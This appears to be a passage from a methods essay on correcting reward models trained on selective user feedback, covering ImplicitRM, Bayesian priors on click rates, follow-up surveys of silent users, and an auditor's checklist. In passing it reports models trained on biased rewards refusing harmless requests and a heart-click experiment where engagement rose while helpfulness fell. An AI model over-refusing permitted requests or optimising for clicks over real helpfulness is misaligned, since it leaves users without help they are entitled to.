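Suppose users copy 14% of some kind of answer. Starting from $p=0.7$ and $e=0.2$, the copied answers count as fully good and the others as 65% good. The average is

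$$0.14\times1+0.86\times0.65=0.70,$$

so the preference network has no reason to move. Starting from $p=0.2$ and $e=0.7$, an uncopied answer counts as 7% good, the average is 0.20, and again nothing moves. Any pair of values whose product is 14% is a resting point. The two losses are also mirror images of each other, and the two networks have the same design. If they began with identical values they would stay identical, and both would end at 37%, the square root of 14%.

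ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ of all the methods tested on each of the three datasets, so something separated the two networks in the experiments. The table compares it with three other methods, including NNPU, an older positive-unlabelled method that assumes the same propensity for every answer.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
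| Plain inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| NNPU | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Which resting point the method reaches could depend on the networks' starting values, the learning rate and when training stops. It could also depend on the frozen language model, which was itself a reward model and already represented much of what people prefer. Wang and colleagues found that small learning rates worked best, but they judged this by the true ratings, which a developer with only copies would not have.

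The simulation also left out the problem that motivates the method. Wang and colleagues argue that people copy good factual answers more often than good chat. But they hid positive labels at random in their data, so every good answer had the same chance of keeping its label. They did give good and bad answers different chances of prompting an action, but a bad answer gets no positive label either way. This is the constant-propensity case, in which the raw copy rates already rank the answers correctly and NNPU's assumption holds. The experiment therefore can't show that ImplicitRM handles propensities that vary between kinds of answer.

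Weng and Engelhard's unrestricted joint model ranked patients backwards under the same arrangement. ImplicitRM avoided that on these datasets, but neither its loss nor its theorem explains why.

In two ablations, the researchers disabled one part of the method at a time. One version set the chance of "positive and passive" to zero, and the other froze the propensity network. The two versions scored 0.24 and 0.22 on HelpSteer, 0.45 and 0.39 on UltraFeedback, and 0.68 and 0.65 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the paper's text and table differ on which scores belong to which version.

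If no silent user can have liked the answer, $w$ is zero for every uncopied answer, and the loss becomes the ordinary classification loss with silence counted as "no". This is the uncorrected method, so this version should have matched its score of 0.12 on HelpSteer. Both versions scored far higher and kept at least 40% of ImplicitRM's gain on every dataset. Either the description leaves out a step or some of the gain comes from how the researchers trained the networks.

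The safety results are more encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained language models with the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models and had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the models' answers to harmful requests. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replacing the uncorrected reward model with ImplicitRM raised the share of safe answers from 84% to 93% on HarmBench, from 90% to 97% on StrongReject and from 77% to 88% on WildGuardMix. For a smaller Qwen3 model, the share rose by 6 to 9 percentage points.

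These gains suggest that ImplicitRM improved the ranking of answers as well as the overall level of the scores. The training algorithm, GRPO, normally rescales the scores for each prompt to a common spread, so a reward model whose scores were all too low by the same factor should have worked equally well. But the judge counted refusals as safe, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Peng and colleagues' reward model became much better at favouring justified refusals but also began to favour refusing many harmless requests, so ImplicitRM needs a test on harmless requests too.

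### Putting the missing knowledge into priors

Morandi and Viswanathan state the outside information explicitly, as a claim about how people click. In their Bayesian method, the developer describes the plausible values of each unknown with a probability distribution, the *prior*, which the data then narrow. The method is also *hierarchical*, meaning that it estimates a separate value for each topic but pulls the estimates for topics with little data towards those for the others.

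The researchers tested the method on 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback that GPT-4 had already scored, counting an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10. An algorithm grouped the prompts into 18 topics. For each topic, the simulation drew a click rate between 2% and 12% for satisfied users and made dissatisfied users 1 to 10 times as likely to click. The researchers then hid the scores and tried to recover the share of good answers from the simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

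| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 62.5% | – |
| Raw mean of the thumbs | 26% | – |
| Weighting by topic | 38% | – |
| Same click rate for satisfied and dissatisfied users | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Two click rates, shared by all topics | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| Two click rates per topic, weak priors | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Two click rates per topic, priors on clicking | 55% | 38% to 72% |

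Each topic gives two counts but has three unknowns, so each model needs another assumption. Assuming that satisfied and dissatisfied users click at equal rates gives a precise estimate of satisfaction among users who click, not among all users. The model with two shared rates overshoots because click rates differ by topic. If its rate for dissatisfied users is higher, it estimates that nearly everyone is satisfied in a topic where both groups rarely click.

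With two rates per topic and weak priors, the model can describe the truth, but the data can't distinguish it from other explanations that fit. The result therefore depends on the priors, even though nobody chose them for that purpose. The interval is 39 points wide but still excludes the true value.

The last model adds two loose priors. One centres the click rate of satisfied users on 7%, and one standard deviation either side spans about 4% to 11%. The other centres $k$, the click rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users, on 2.5, and one standard deviation either side spans about 1.4 to 4.6.

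A rough calculation shows how much these numbers contribute. About 4.4% of the answers received a thumbs-up. If 7% of satisfied users click, then 4.4 divided by 7, or 62%, are satisfied, which is almost exactly right. Using $k=2.5$ with the raw mean gives 47%, and the model's 55% lies between the two. Centring the click rate on 10% would have changed the first result to 44%, and centring it on 5% would have changed it to 87%.

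The 7% figure is also the midpoint of the range from which the simulation drew its click rates. Morandi and Viswanathan describe it as the kind of fact an operator can read off a dashboard, but a dashboard shows thumbs-up as a share of all conversations. To turn that into a click rate among satisfied users, the operator would also need to know how many users are satisfied.

To set the centres, they propose assuming that half the users are satisfied. The centre for the click rate is then twice the share of conversations with a thumbs-up, and the centre for $k$ is the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. Putting these two values back into the formulas always gives 50% satisfaction. For the chatbot that satisfies 80% of its users and gets thumbs-up on 0.8% of conversations and thumbs-down on 1%, this method gives a click rate of 1.6% and a $k$ of 1.25, while the true values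 are 1% and 5.

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the priors are wide enough to accommodate such errors for any satisfaction rate between 30% and 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. But the deployed system they cite as motivation has an estimated quality of 83%. Their test was unlikely to expose the problem because it used a true share of 62.5%, which is close to 50%.

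The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times, and the 95% interval contained the true share every time. The intervals from the model that assumed equal click rates never contained it. They were typically 6 points wide, around an estimate that was about 26 points off. The successful intervals were typically 40 points wide, so a company often couldn't use them to tell whether satisfaction was above 50%.

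All 50 runs used the same answers and drew new click rates from the same ranges, so the prior for satisfied users' clicking was centred correctly in every run. The researchers did test the other prior indirectly, by changing the maximum $k$ in the simulation but not in the prior.

| Largest $k$ in the simulation | Error of the raw mean | Error of the model with priors on clicking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
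| 3 | 18 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 36 points | 8 points |
| 30 | 43 points | 13 points |

This is decent evidence that the method tolerates a moderately wrong prior for $k$, and the interval contained the true value in all four cases. But in the first row, where dissatisfied users were no more likely to click than satisfied ones, the correction made the estimate worse. Morandi and Viswanathan advise operators to move the centres of both priors and see whether the estimate changes, but they don't report doing this for the 7% figure.

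The simulation was easier than a real deployment in other ways too. About 17% of the answers received feedback, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers give for deployed systems, and every click matched the user's opinion. The topic algorithm also left about 49% of the answers ungrouped, and the researchers dropped them. In a real product those would be the answers to unusual requests, and an estimate without them describes only conversations that resemble many others.

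### What each method needs

The three methods differ most in where the missing information comes from.

| | Heckman's model | ImplicitRM | Hierarchical Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Ratings, plus a record of items without one | Copies or hearts | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down |
| What it estimates | Average rating of each answer | Chance that a user likes each answer | Share of good answers per topic and overall |
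| Main assumption | Normal errors with one correlation | Every copy means approval | Quality is the only thing within a topic that affects clicking |
| Outside information | Something that changes clicking but not opinion | None built in, though the data can't separate its two networks | Typical click rates |
| If that information is wrong or absent | Large errors, sometimes hidden by wide intervals | Scores may partly measure readiness to click | The estimate moves towards whatever the priors imply |

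Only the first two can train a reward model. The Bayesian model estimates an average for each topic, so it can't rank the four answers to an UltraFeedback prompt, which all share a topic. A developer could group answers by tone instead, but would then need a prior for how readily people click on warm and plain answers, and operators are much less familiar with that than with an overall click rate.

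ImplicitRM would be easier to trust if it had its own instrument. Search engines face the same problem, because people click a result partly for its relevance and partly for its position on the page. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) studied models that add a relevance score to a position score. They prove that these models can separate the two scores using clicks only if the same documents, or documents with similar features, appear in different positions. These overlaps must also link all the positions, directly or through other positions. For example, if some documents appear in both positions 1 and 2, and others in both 2 and 3, then all three positions can be compared.

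The equivalent for a chatbot is to show similar answers with different feedback buttons and give the propensity network, but not the preference network, each user's button as an input. The two networks would then no longer be interchangeable. This still wouldn't determine the overall level, because doubling every click rate and halving every estimate of liking would fit the data equally well. Varying the button alone also won't reveal whether a warm answer makes people more willing to click whichever button they see.

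Hager and colleagues warn that a search engine's placement of documents can amplify the bias in an imperfect model of behaviour if the model's errors are related to that placement. This can happen even when the data are rich enough to separate relevance from position.

### Tests on real gaps

Wang and colleagues tested their method by starting with complete ratings and hiding some of them by a rule they had written, as did Morandi and Viswanathan. Neither group tested on real gaps with a known answer. Morandi and Viswanathan leave a test on a deployed system with independent labels to future work.

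Researchers in other fields have run such tests, with mixed results. On the Yahoo radio data, Marlin and colleagues' model of why listeners rate songs achieved only part of the possible improvement, even when given the right probabilities as a hint.

Weng and Engelhard used the health records of 33,137 children, of whom 1.28% had an autism diagnosis by the study's cut-off date. They tested their models on children whose records continued past the age of nine, and treated those still without a diagnosis as not autistic. These labels are mostly reliable, though some people are diagnosed later. Every positive-unlabelled method they tried clearly beat the naive method. The best model also used the timing of diagnoses, which helped because nobody knew which of the hundreds of features affected how soon a child was diagnosed.

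The largest test uses data from the Chinese search engine Baidu, which released a log of real clicks along with experts' judgments of the same kind of results. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) found that standard corrections for click bias did not clearly improve ranking. Measured against the experts' labels, every model trained on clicks did worse than BM25, a decades-old formula based on matching words, even when the model had the BM25 score as an input. The corrections may have failed, or Baidu's users and its experts may have wanted different things from a search result.

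## Collecting feedback so that gaps can be corrected and checked

Correcting for informative gaps requires information that ordinary feedback logs lack. Heckman's model needs a variable that affects whether people give feedback but not what they think, and Morandi and Viswanathan's method needs an estimate of how likely satisfied users are to click. A team still planning its data collection can arrange to get both.

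### Logging requests as well as judgments

A blank in a feedback log can mean that nobody asked for a judgment or that somebody declined to give one. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan keep these apart with two indicators, one for whether the developer requested a label and one for whether the annotator returned it. The feedback propensity is then a product:

$$P(\text{judgment})=P(\text{request})\times P(\text{judgment}\mid\text{request}).$$

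If the developer chooses items by a recorded rule, it knows exactly how likely each item was to be selected, and only the chance of a response can depend on the unseen verdict. Suppose a company asks for feedback in 5% of coding chats and gets it in 40% of those. In cooking chats, it asks 20% of the time and gets feedback in 10% of those. Both topics yield judgments on 2% of chats, but 60% of requests in coding chats went unanswered, compared with 90% in cooking chats. Selective nonresponse could therefore bias the cooking data much more, and an analyst who had only the judgments could not detect this difference.

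Anthropic provides this kind of record for Claude Code, its coding agent. The software logs one event when a satisfaction survey appears and another when the user replies, and a shared ID links the two. A fuller log for a feedback project would hold the following.

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Every eligible item, with or without a request | Comparing judged items with the rest |
| Probability of the request, saved at the time of the draw | Exact weights for the developer's own sampling |
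| Whether and when the request appeared on screen | Telling silence from a page that failed to load |
| Outcome: verdict, tie, "cannot judge", skip, dismissal or expiry | Treating each kind of gap differently |
| Reason for a skip | Telling close comparisons from hard ones |
| Rater's pseudonym, position in the session, active time | Finding fatigue and differences between groups |
| Raw votes and strength ratings | Undoing a rule that dropped ties or minority views |

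The reasons offered for skipping need some thought, because "don't know" can mean several things. *Scale sensitive response behavior*, a survey methods article, repeats Krosnick and Fabrigar's 1997 list of why people choose it, apart from ignorance: they have mixed feelings or a neutral view and see no middle option, they don't understand the question or the scale, or they want to save effort. A separate tie button removes some of these causes. The menu of reasons should also cover technical faults. In *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Ibrahim describes having to compare a second answer with a first one that had never loaded, and asks for a button to report that.

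Raters should see the items in random order. They tire, so a fixed order can give the later items systematically worse labels (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, 2023, *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*).

Finally, the developer should write down which conversations could enter the sample, so that readers can see whom the results leave out. Anthropic did this for a pilot in which it analysed user data for outside researchers. Each run drew about 250,000 conversations from a fixed window in April and May 2026. None came from Team, Enterprise or API customers, and the Claude Code sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Feedback data seldom comes with such a description. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used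 to collect it.

### Asking a random sample of the silent users

The most valuable addition to the log is a set of judgments from people who would not have volunteered them. Hansen and Hurwitz developed the method for postal surveys in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946). The researcher interviews a random sample of the people who did not return the questionnaire. Interviews cost far more than mailed questionnaires, but a modest number is enough because each person interviewed represents a known number of other nonrespondents.

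Take the chatbot whose users rate 2% of conversations, with 40% of the ratings positive. A million conversations, each with a different user, produce 8,000 thumbs-up, 12,000 thumbs-down and 980,000 silences. The developer picks 1,000 silent users at random and asks whether the answer satisfied them. All of them reply, and 808 say yes. Each reply represents 980 conversations, and the estimate for all users is

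$$0.02\times0.40+0.98\times0.808=80\%.$$

The 95% margin of error comes almost entirely from the 1,000 replies:

$$1.96\times0.98\times\sqrt{\frac{0.808\times0.192}{1{,}000}}\approx2.4\text{ points}.$$

The 20,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings add little precision here. If the developer had ignored them and surveyed 1,000 people drawn from all users, the margin of error would have been 2.5 points.

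The thumbs become useful again once the developer has used the survey to estimate the click ratio $k$. At 80% satisfaction, $k$ is 6, with a range of roughly 5.2 to 7.0 given the margin of error. A thousand survey replies are too few to train a reward model, but the developer can use them to decide how to weight the far more numerous thumbs. This requires a separate $k$ for each type of answer that might affect clicking. With 500 follow-ups on warm answers and 500 on plain ones, the developer could measure the difference in satisfaction to within about 5 points.

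All of this depends on nearly everyone replying, because people the developer picks at random can still choose not to reply. Suppose only 400 of the 1,000 do, and again 80.8% of them are satisfied. The other 600 could all be satisfied or all dissatisfied, so overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 32% to 91%.

Applying the method a second time is better. The developer picks 100 of the 600 at random and tries much harder to reach them, with a phone call or a payment. If 90 reply, the share of users with no information in the data falls from 59% to about 6%, though the smaller sample adds roughly 5 points of noise either way. Some people will never reply. Rao (1986), in *Ratio estimation with subsampling the nonrespondents*, calls them the hard core and proposes estimators for samples that contain them. A developer who does not want to assume anything about them can use Manski's bounds,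 which are now narrow enough to be useful.

The developer should randomly select users for the survey before they see the answer. If the request appears only after a conversation ends normally, users who closed the window in annoyance will never see it. Sampling from all users, including those who clicked thumbs up or down, also lets the developer check whether the survey and the thumbs ratings measure the same thing.

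### Requests that products already make

Anthropic's *Data usage* describes one such survey. Users of Claude Code sometimes see the question "How is Claude doing this session?", and a setting controls the probability that it appears. Choosing "Dismiss" counts as a reply. The survey misses some people entirely because it is off by default for anyone who has disabled telemetry. The replies measure satisfaction with a whole session rather than a single answer, and Anthropic rules out training models on them.

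After rating the session, a user may see a second question asking for permission to upload the transcript. This order is worth copying because the developer then knows how the users who refuse rated their sessions. Suppose 800 users rate their session as good and 200 as bad, and then 10% of the first group and 30% of the second share a transcript. Only 57% of the 140 transcripts come from good sessions, compared with 80% of all rated sessions. The developer can restore the 80% share by counting each transcript from a good session 10 times and each one from a bad session 3.3 times. Developers can thus use answers to a quick question that most people answer to correct for gaps in a more demanding one, as long as nothing that matters besides the rating affects who shares.

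According to Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its workspace for developers, users occasionally see two answers to their prompt side by side and choose one, and Google records both answers and the choice. An auditor would want a record of the comparisons that users ignored just as much, but the policy doesn't mention one.

ChatGPT has shown users similar choices, and complaints on OpenAI's forum suggest how these can create further gaps. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, one user writes that they delete the chat when asked to choose. In *Stupid Feature*, another objects to choosing between two almost identical answers, or between two wrong ones. A few posts can't show how common this is, but a deleted chat may disappear from the sampling frame. The developer should therefore keep a count of requests that remains after chats are deleted, and should offer the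 options "about the same", "both bad" and "not now".

### "Don't know" or a forced choice

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. The case against it rests largely on *The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002), which analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People with the least education chose the option most often. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that it encourages people to avoid the work of forming an opinion, so it shrinks the sample without improving the data.

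Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this advice online with 4,810 Americans and eight political questions. Everyone could skip a question, but only a random half saw a "don't know" option. The half without that option skipped 10 times in 19,240, while the other half declined to give an opinion 2,868 times, or 15% of the time. A developer therefore shouldn't take a very low skip rate as evidence that raters almost always have a view.

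The option to give no opinion shifted the overall balance of opinion by an average of one point, which was not statistically significant. It mattered more for people who knew little about politics. They split about evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when the option was missing, but when it was offered, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. On two other questions, leaving out the option reversed whether the best-informed or the least-informed people appeared more supportive of the policy. If feedback works the same way, forced choices would make laypeople look indifferent between technical answers when some of them do have a preference.

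Offering a "don't know" option also leaves the least informed people underrepresented, because they used it more than 20% of the time, compared with about 10% for the best informed. Elkjær and Wlezien also cite research by Berinsky, who found that "don't know" lets people hide opinions they expect others to condemn. A rater who prefers a flattering answer but knows the guidelines warn against flattery could use the option to hide that preference. Whether a rating is missing would then depend on which answer the rater preferred.

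The usual alternative is to force a choice and ask how strong the preference is. In Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023), raters place each pair on a scale from 1 to 8 with no midpoint, choosing 4 or 5 if the answers deserve a tie, so every completed item has a direction and a strength. Kaufmann and colleagues report on an experiment in which people found a slider slightly harder to use than buttons that allowed them to decline, but the system learned significantly more from the slider. The strength rating only helps if developers keep it. They commonly reduce it to a winner and a loser for training, which treats a reluctant 4 the same as a strong preference.

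Confidence ratings don't fully replace "don't know" either. On the estate tax, 38.5% of the people who were offered "don't know" chose it, yet 79% of those who gave an opinion felt fairly or extremely sure of it. This implies that some people who would have said "don't know" felt sure when they had to choose. The experiment doesn't show whether they had real opinions that the option would have left unrecorded, as Krosnick and colleagues would argue, or became sure of opinions they had just invented.

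A sensible compromise is to offer a tie and "cannot judge" as separate buttons, then ask a random half of those who choose "cannot judge" which way they lean. The developer can record the leans in a separate column and train with and without them. Elkjær and Wlezien did something similar when they repeated three questions without such an option, and one participant told them to treat the second reply as "forced and therefore invalid". That objection seems right for questions of law or medicine, but the lean is probably worth keeping for questions of taste, where a rater's hunch is roughly what the developer wants to know.

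### Paying for skips and passing them on

A "cannot judge" button is of little use if raters lose money by pressing it. Suppose a rater earns $2 per judgment and nothing for a skip, and needs four minutes of reading to discover that she can't judge a comparison. She will be paid for that time only if she guesses. Paying $2 for skips as well would reward unnecessary skipping, since a rater who skipped every item after ten seconds would make $720 an hour. Hourly pay avoids both problems, provided that productivity targets credit the time spent on skipped items and accuracy scores exclude those items.

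Paying annotators more is unlikely to fix the problems caused by a bad rule. Kaufmann and colleagues cite several studies in which performance bonuses did not improve labels, and some evidence that higher wages increase the number of labels but not their quality.

Passing a skipped item to the next rater, as many teams will want to do, can hide the gap completely. In the earlier example, a fluent but wrong answer wins by 60 to 40 when the raters who notice the error abstain. If the software reassigns each skipped item until somebody judges it, the dataset has no blanks, but the wrong answer still wins 60% of the time.

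When a skipped comparison is judged later, the log should keep the original skip beside the verdict. The developer can also treat skips as Hansen and Hurwitz treated unreturned forms. For example, it can pick 300 of 900 skipped comparisons at random, give them to people with the right expertise and no time limit, and count each verdict three times. This costs less than sending every skipped comparison to an expert, and each verdict has a known weight.

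Raters should, however, be free to refuse distressing material without giving a reason or losing pay, because repeated exposure to abuse or suicide can harm them and no dataset requires that one particular person read it. Refusals cause fewer statistical problems if raters can rule out whole categories in advance. Someone who opts out of all prompts about suicide makes that choice before seeing any answers, so the gap depends on the topic and the rater, which are both recorded. Raters also need the right to refuse halfway through reading, although that refusal may depend on the answers too. If nobody will accept a category, the developer should report that its reward model has no human feedback on it.

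### Randomising the request

A follow-up survey shows what silent users think at one moment. To study selection continuously, the developer can vary how it asks for feedback. Suppose 10,000 randomly chosen users see the ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, another 10,000 see a prominent request with a small reward, and the true satisfaction rate is 80% in both groups.

| | Ordinary thumbs | Prominent request |
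|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users who click | 1% | 18% |
| Dissatisfied users who click | 6% | 28% |
| All users who click | 2% | 20% |
| Positive share of clicks | 40% | 72% |

The developer sees only the last two rows, but they are enough to reject the hypothesis that feedback is missing completely at random. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if silence were unrelated to satisfaction, the positive shares would be about equal. They differ by 32 points, with a margin of error of about 7. Repeating the comparison within each topic tests whether feedback is missing at random given the topic, a test that is impossible with an ordinary log.

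If the shares were equal, the developer could conclude much less, because a request that made both kinds of user click ten times as often would leave the share at 40%. The developer can calculate from the two groups that $k$ is 3.9 times as large with the ordinary thumbs as with the prominent request, but not that the values are 6 and 1.6. To find the values themselves, the developer can use the follow-up survey or rely on the assumptions in Heckman's model.

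As with any instrument, the request must not change what people think. Giving both groups the same neutral survey afterwards would test this, because their satisfaction should match if the request had no effect on their opinions. The reward must not depend on the verdict, each user should stay in one group, and both groups should use the same mix of language models.

The items sent to raters also need to vary. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan warn that a rule for selecting items can be highly informative for the classifier but fail to identify how abstention works. In the simplest version of their model, the chance of a label depends on $\eta_0+\eta_1U$, where $U$ is uncertainty. If an active learning algorithm sends raters only evenly split items, $U$ is always 0.69, and the data determine only the sum $\eta_0+0.69\,\eta_1$. Nobody could then tell whether raters abstain because the items are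 close or because they abstain on everything. Including some easy items at random solves the problem.

### Testing on what the filters removed

Developers usually test a reward model on feedback that they set aside from the training data. That feedback passed through the same filters, so the test repeats whatever distortion the filters caused. In the earlier example, the plain answer and the warm answer each satisfied 80% of users, but $k$ was 5 for the plain answer and 0.5 for the warm one.

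| | Plain answer | Warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's estimate | 44% | 89% |
| Positive share of held-out thumbs | 44% | 89% |
| Satisfied users in a random sample | 80% | 80% |

The model's estimates are perfect on the held-out thumbs ratings because training minimised the average loss over rated items ($R=1$), and the test measures the average loss over more rated items. A model that correctly estimated 80% for both answers would look badly miscalibrated on this test, and the developer would probably reject it.

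A sound test set starts with a random draw from the target population, before any of the filters apply. The developer then gets a judgment on every item, or nearly every item. If 5% of the items remain blank, the missing judgments can shift the measured accuracy by at most 5 points, and the developer can report that range. The developer should not use the set for training or for choosing between models, and should replace it as the language model's answers change. The judgments also have to come from the right people. Paid experts can judge whether a legal answer is correct, but only users can say whether it satisfied them.

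A single accuracy figure can still hide poor performance on the comparisons that raters tend to skip. Suppose the test set has 750 comparisons that raters judged right away, 150 that the first rater skipped, and 100 ties. If the reward model picks the preferred answer in 76% of the first group and 56% of the second, its accuracy on the two groups together is 73%, even though it does little better than chance on the skipped comparisons. With 150 items, the 56% has a margin of error of about 8 points. To reduce that to 5 points, the developer would need around 380 skipped comparisons, and should then give each one less weight in the overall accuracy. Accuracy can't be measured on ties, because neither answer is preferred, but the developer can report how often the model scores one answer far above the other.

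The last test is to train language models with and without the correction, assign users to them at random, and compare the results on measures other than clicks, because in Meta's heart experiment hearts rose while helpfulness fell. Better measures include the satisfaction of randomly surveyed users, factual accuracy, completed tasks and refusals of harmless requests. Surveying some users again a week later would help, because a person who liked a drafted message may regret having sent it.

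Where random assignment isn't possible, a before-and-after comparison is a weaker substitute. Anthropic timed its Claude Code sample to include a model release, which let the evaluation group METR compare usage before and after the release. But people may bring different tasks to a new model, so a change in the results may not come from the model's answers.

### A checklist for an auditor

1. **Frame.** Which conversations had no chance of selection, and how many were there?
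2. **Requests.** Can the log distinguish an item with no request from one where somebody ignored, skipped or dismissed the request?
3. **Probabilities.** Did the developer save each item's chance of selection at the time of the draw?
4. **Random sample.** What share of randomly chosen people replied, and how wide are the worst-case bounds for the rest?
5. **Click ratio.** What is $k$ for each type of answer, and does the figure come from a survey or from a guess?
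6. **Skips.** Could raters skip or refuse without losing pay or status, and does the log still show the skip after someone else has judged the item?
7. **Raw votes.** Do ties, minority votes and strength ratings still exist somewhere?
8. **Variation.** Did the developer change the request at random, and did the positive share move?
9. **Test set.** Did it pass through any filter that the training data passed through?
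10. **Results.** How does the reward model do on skipped and tied items, and how do the trained language models compare on outcomes other than clicks?
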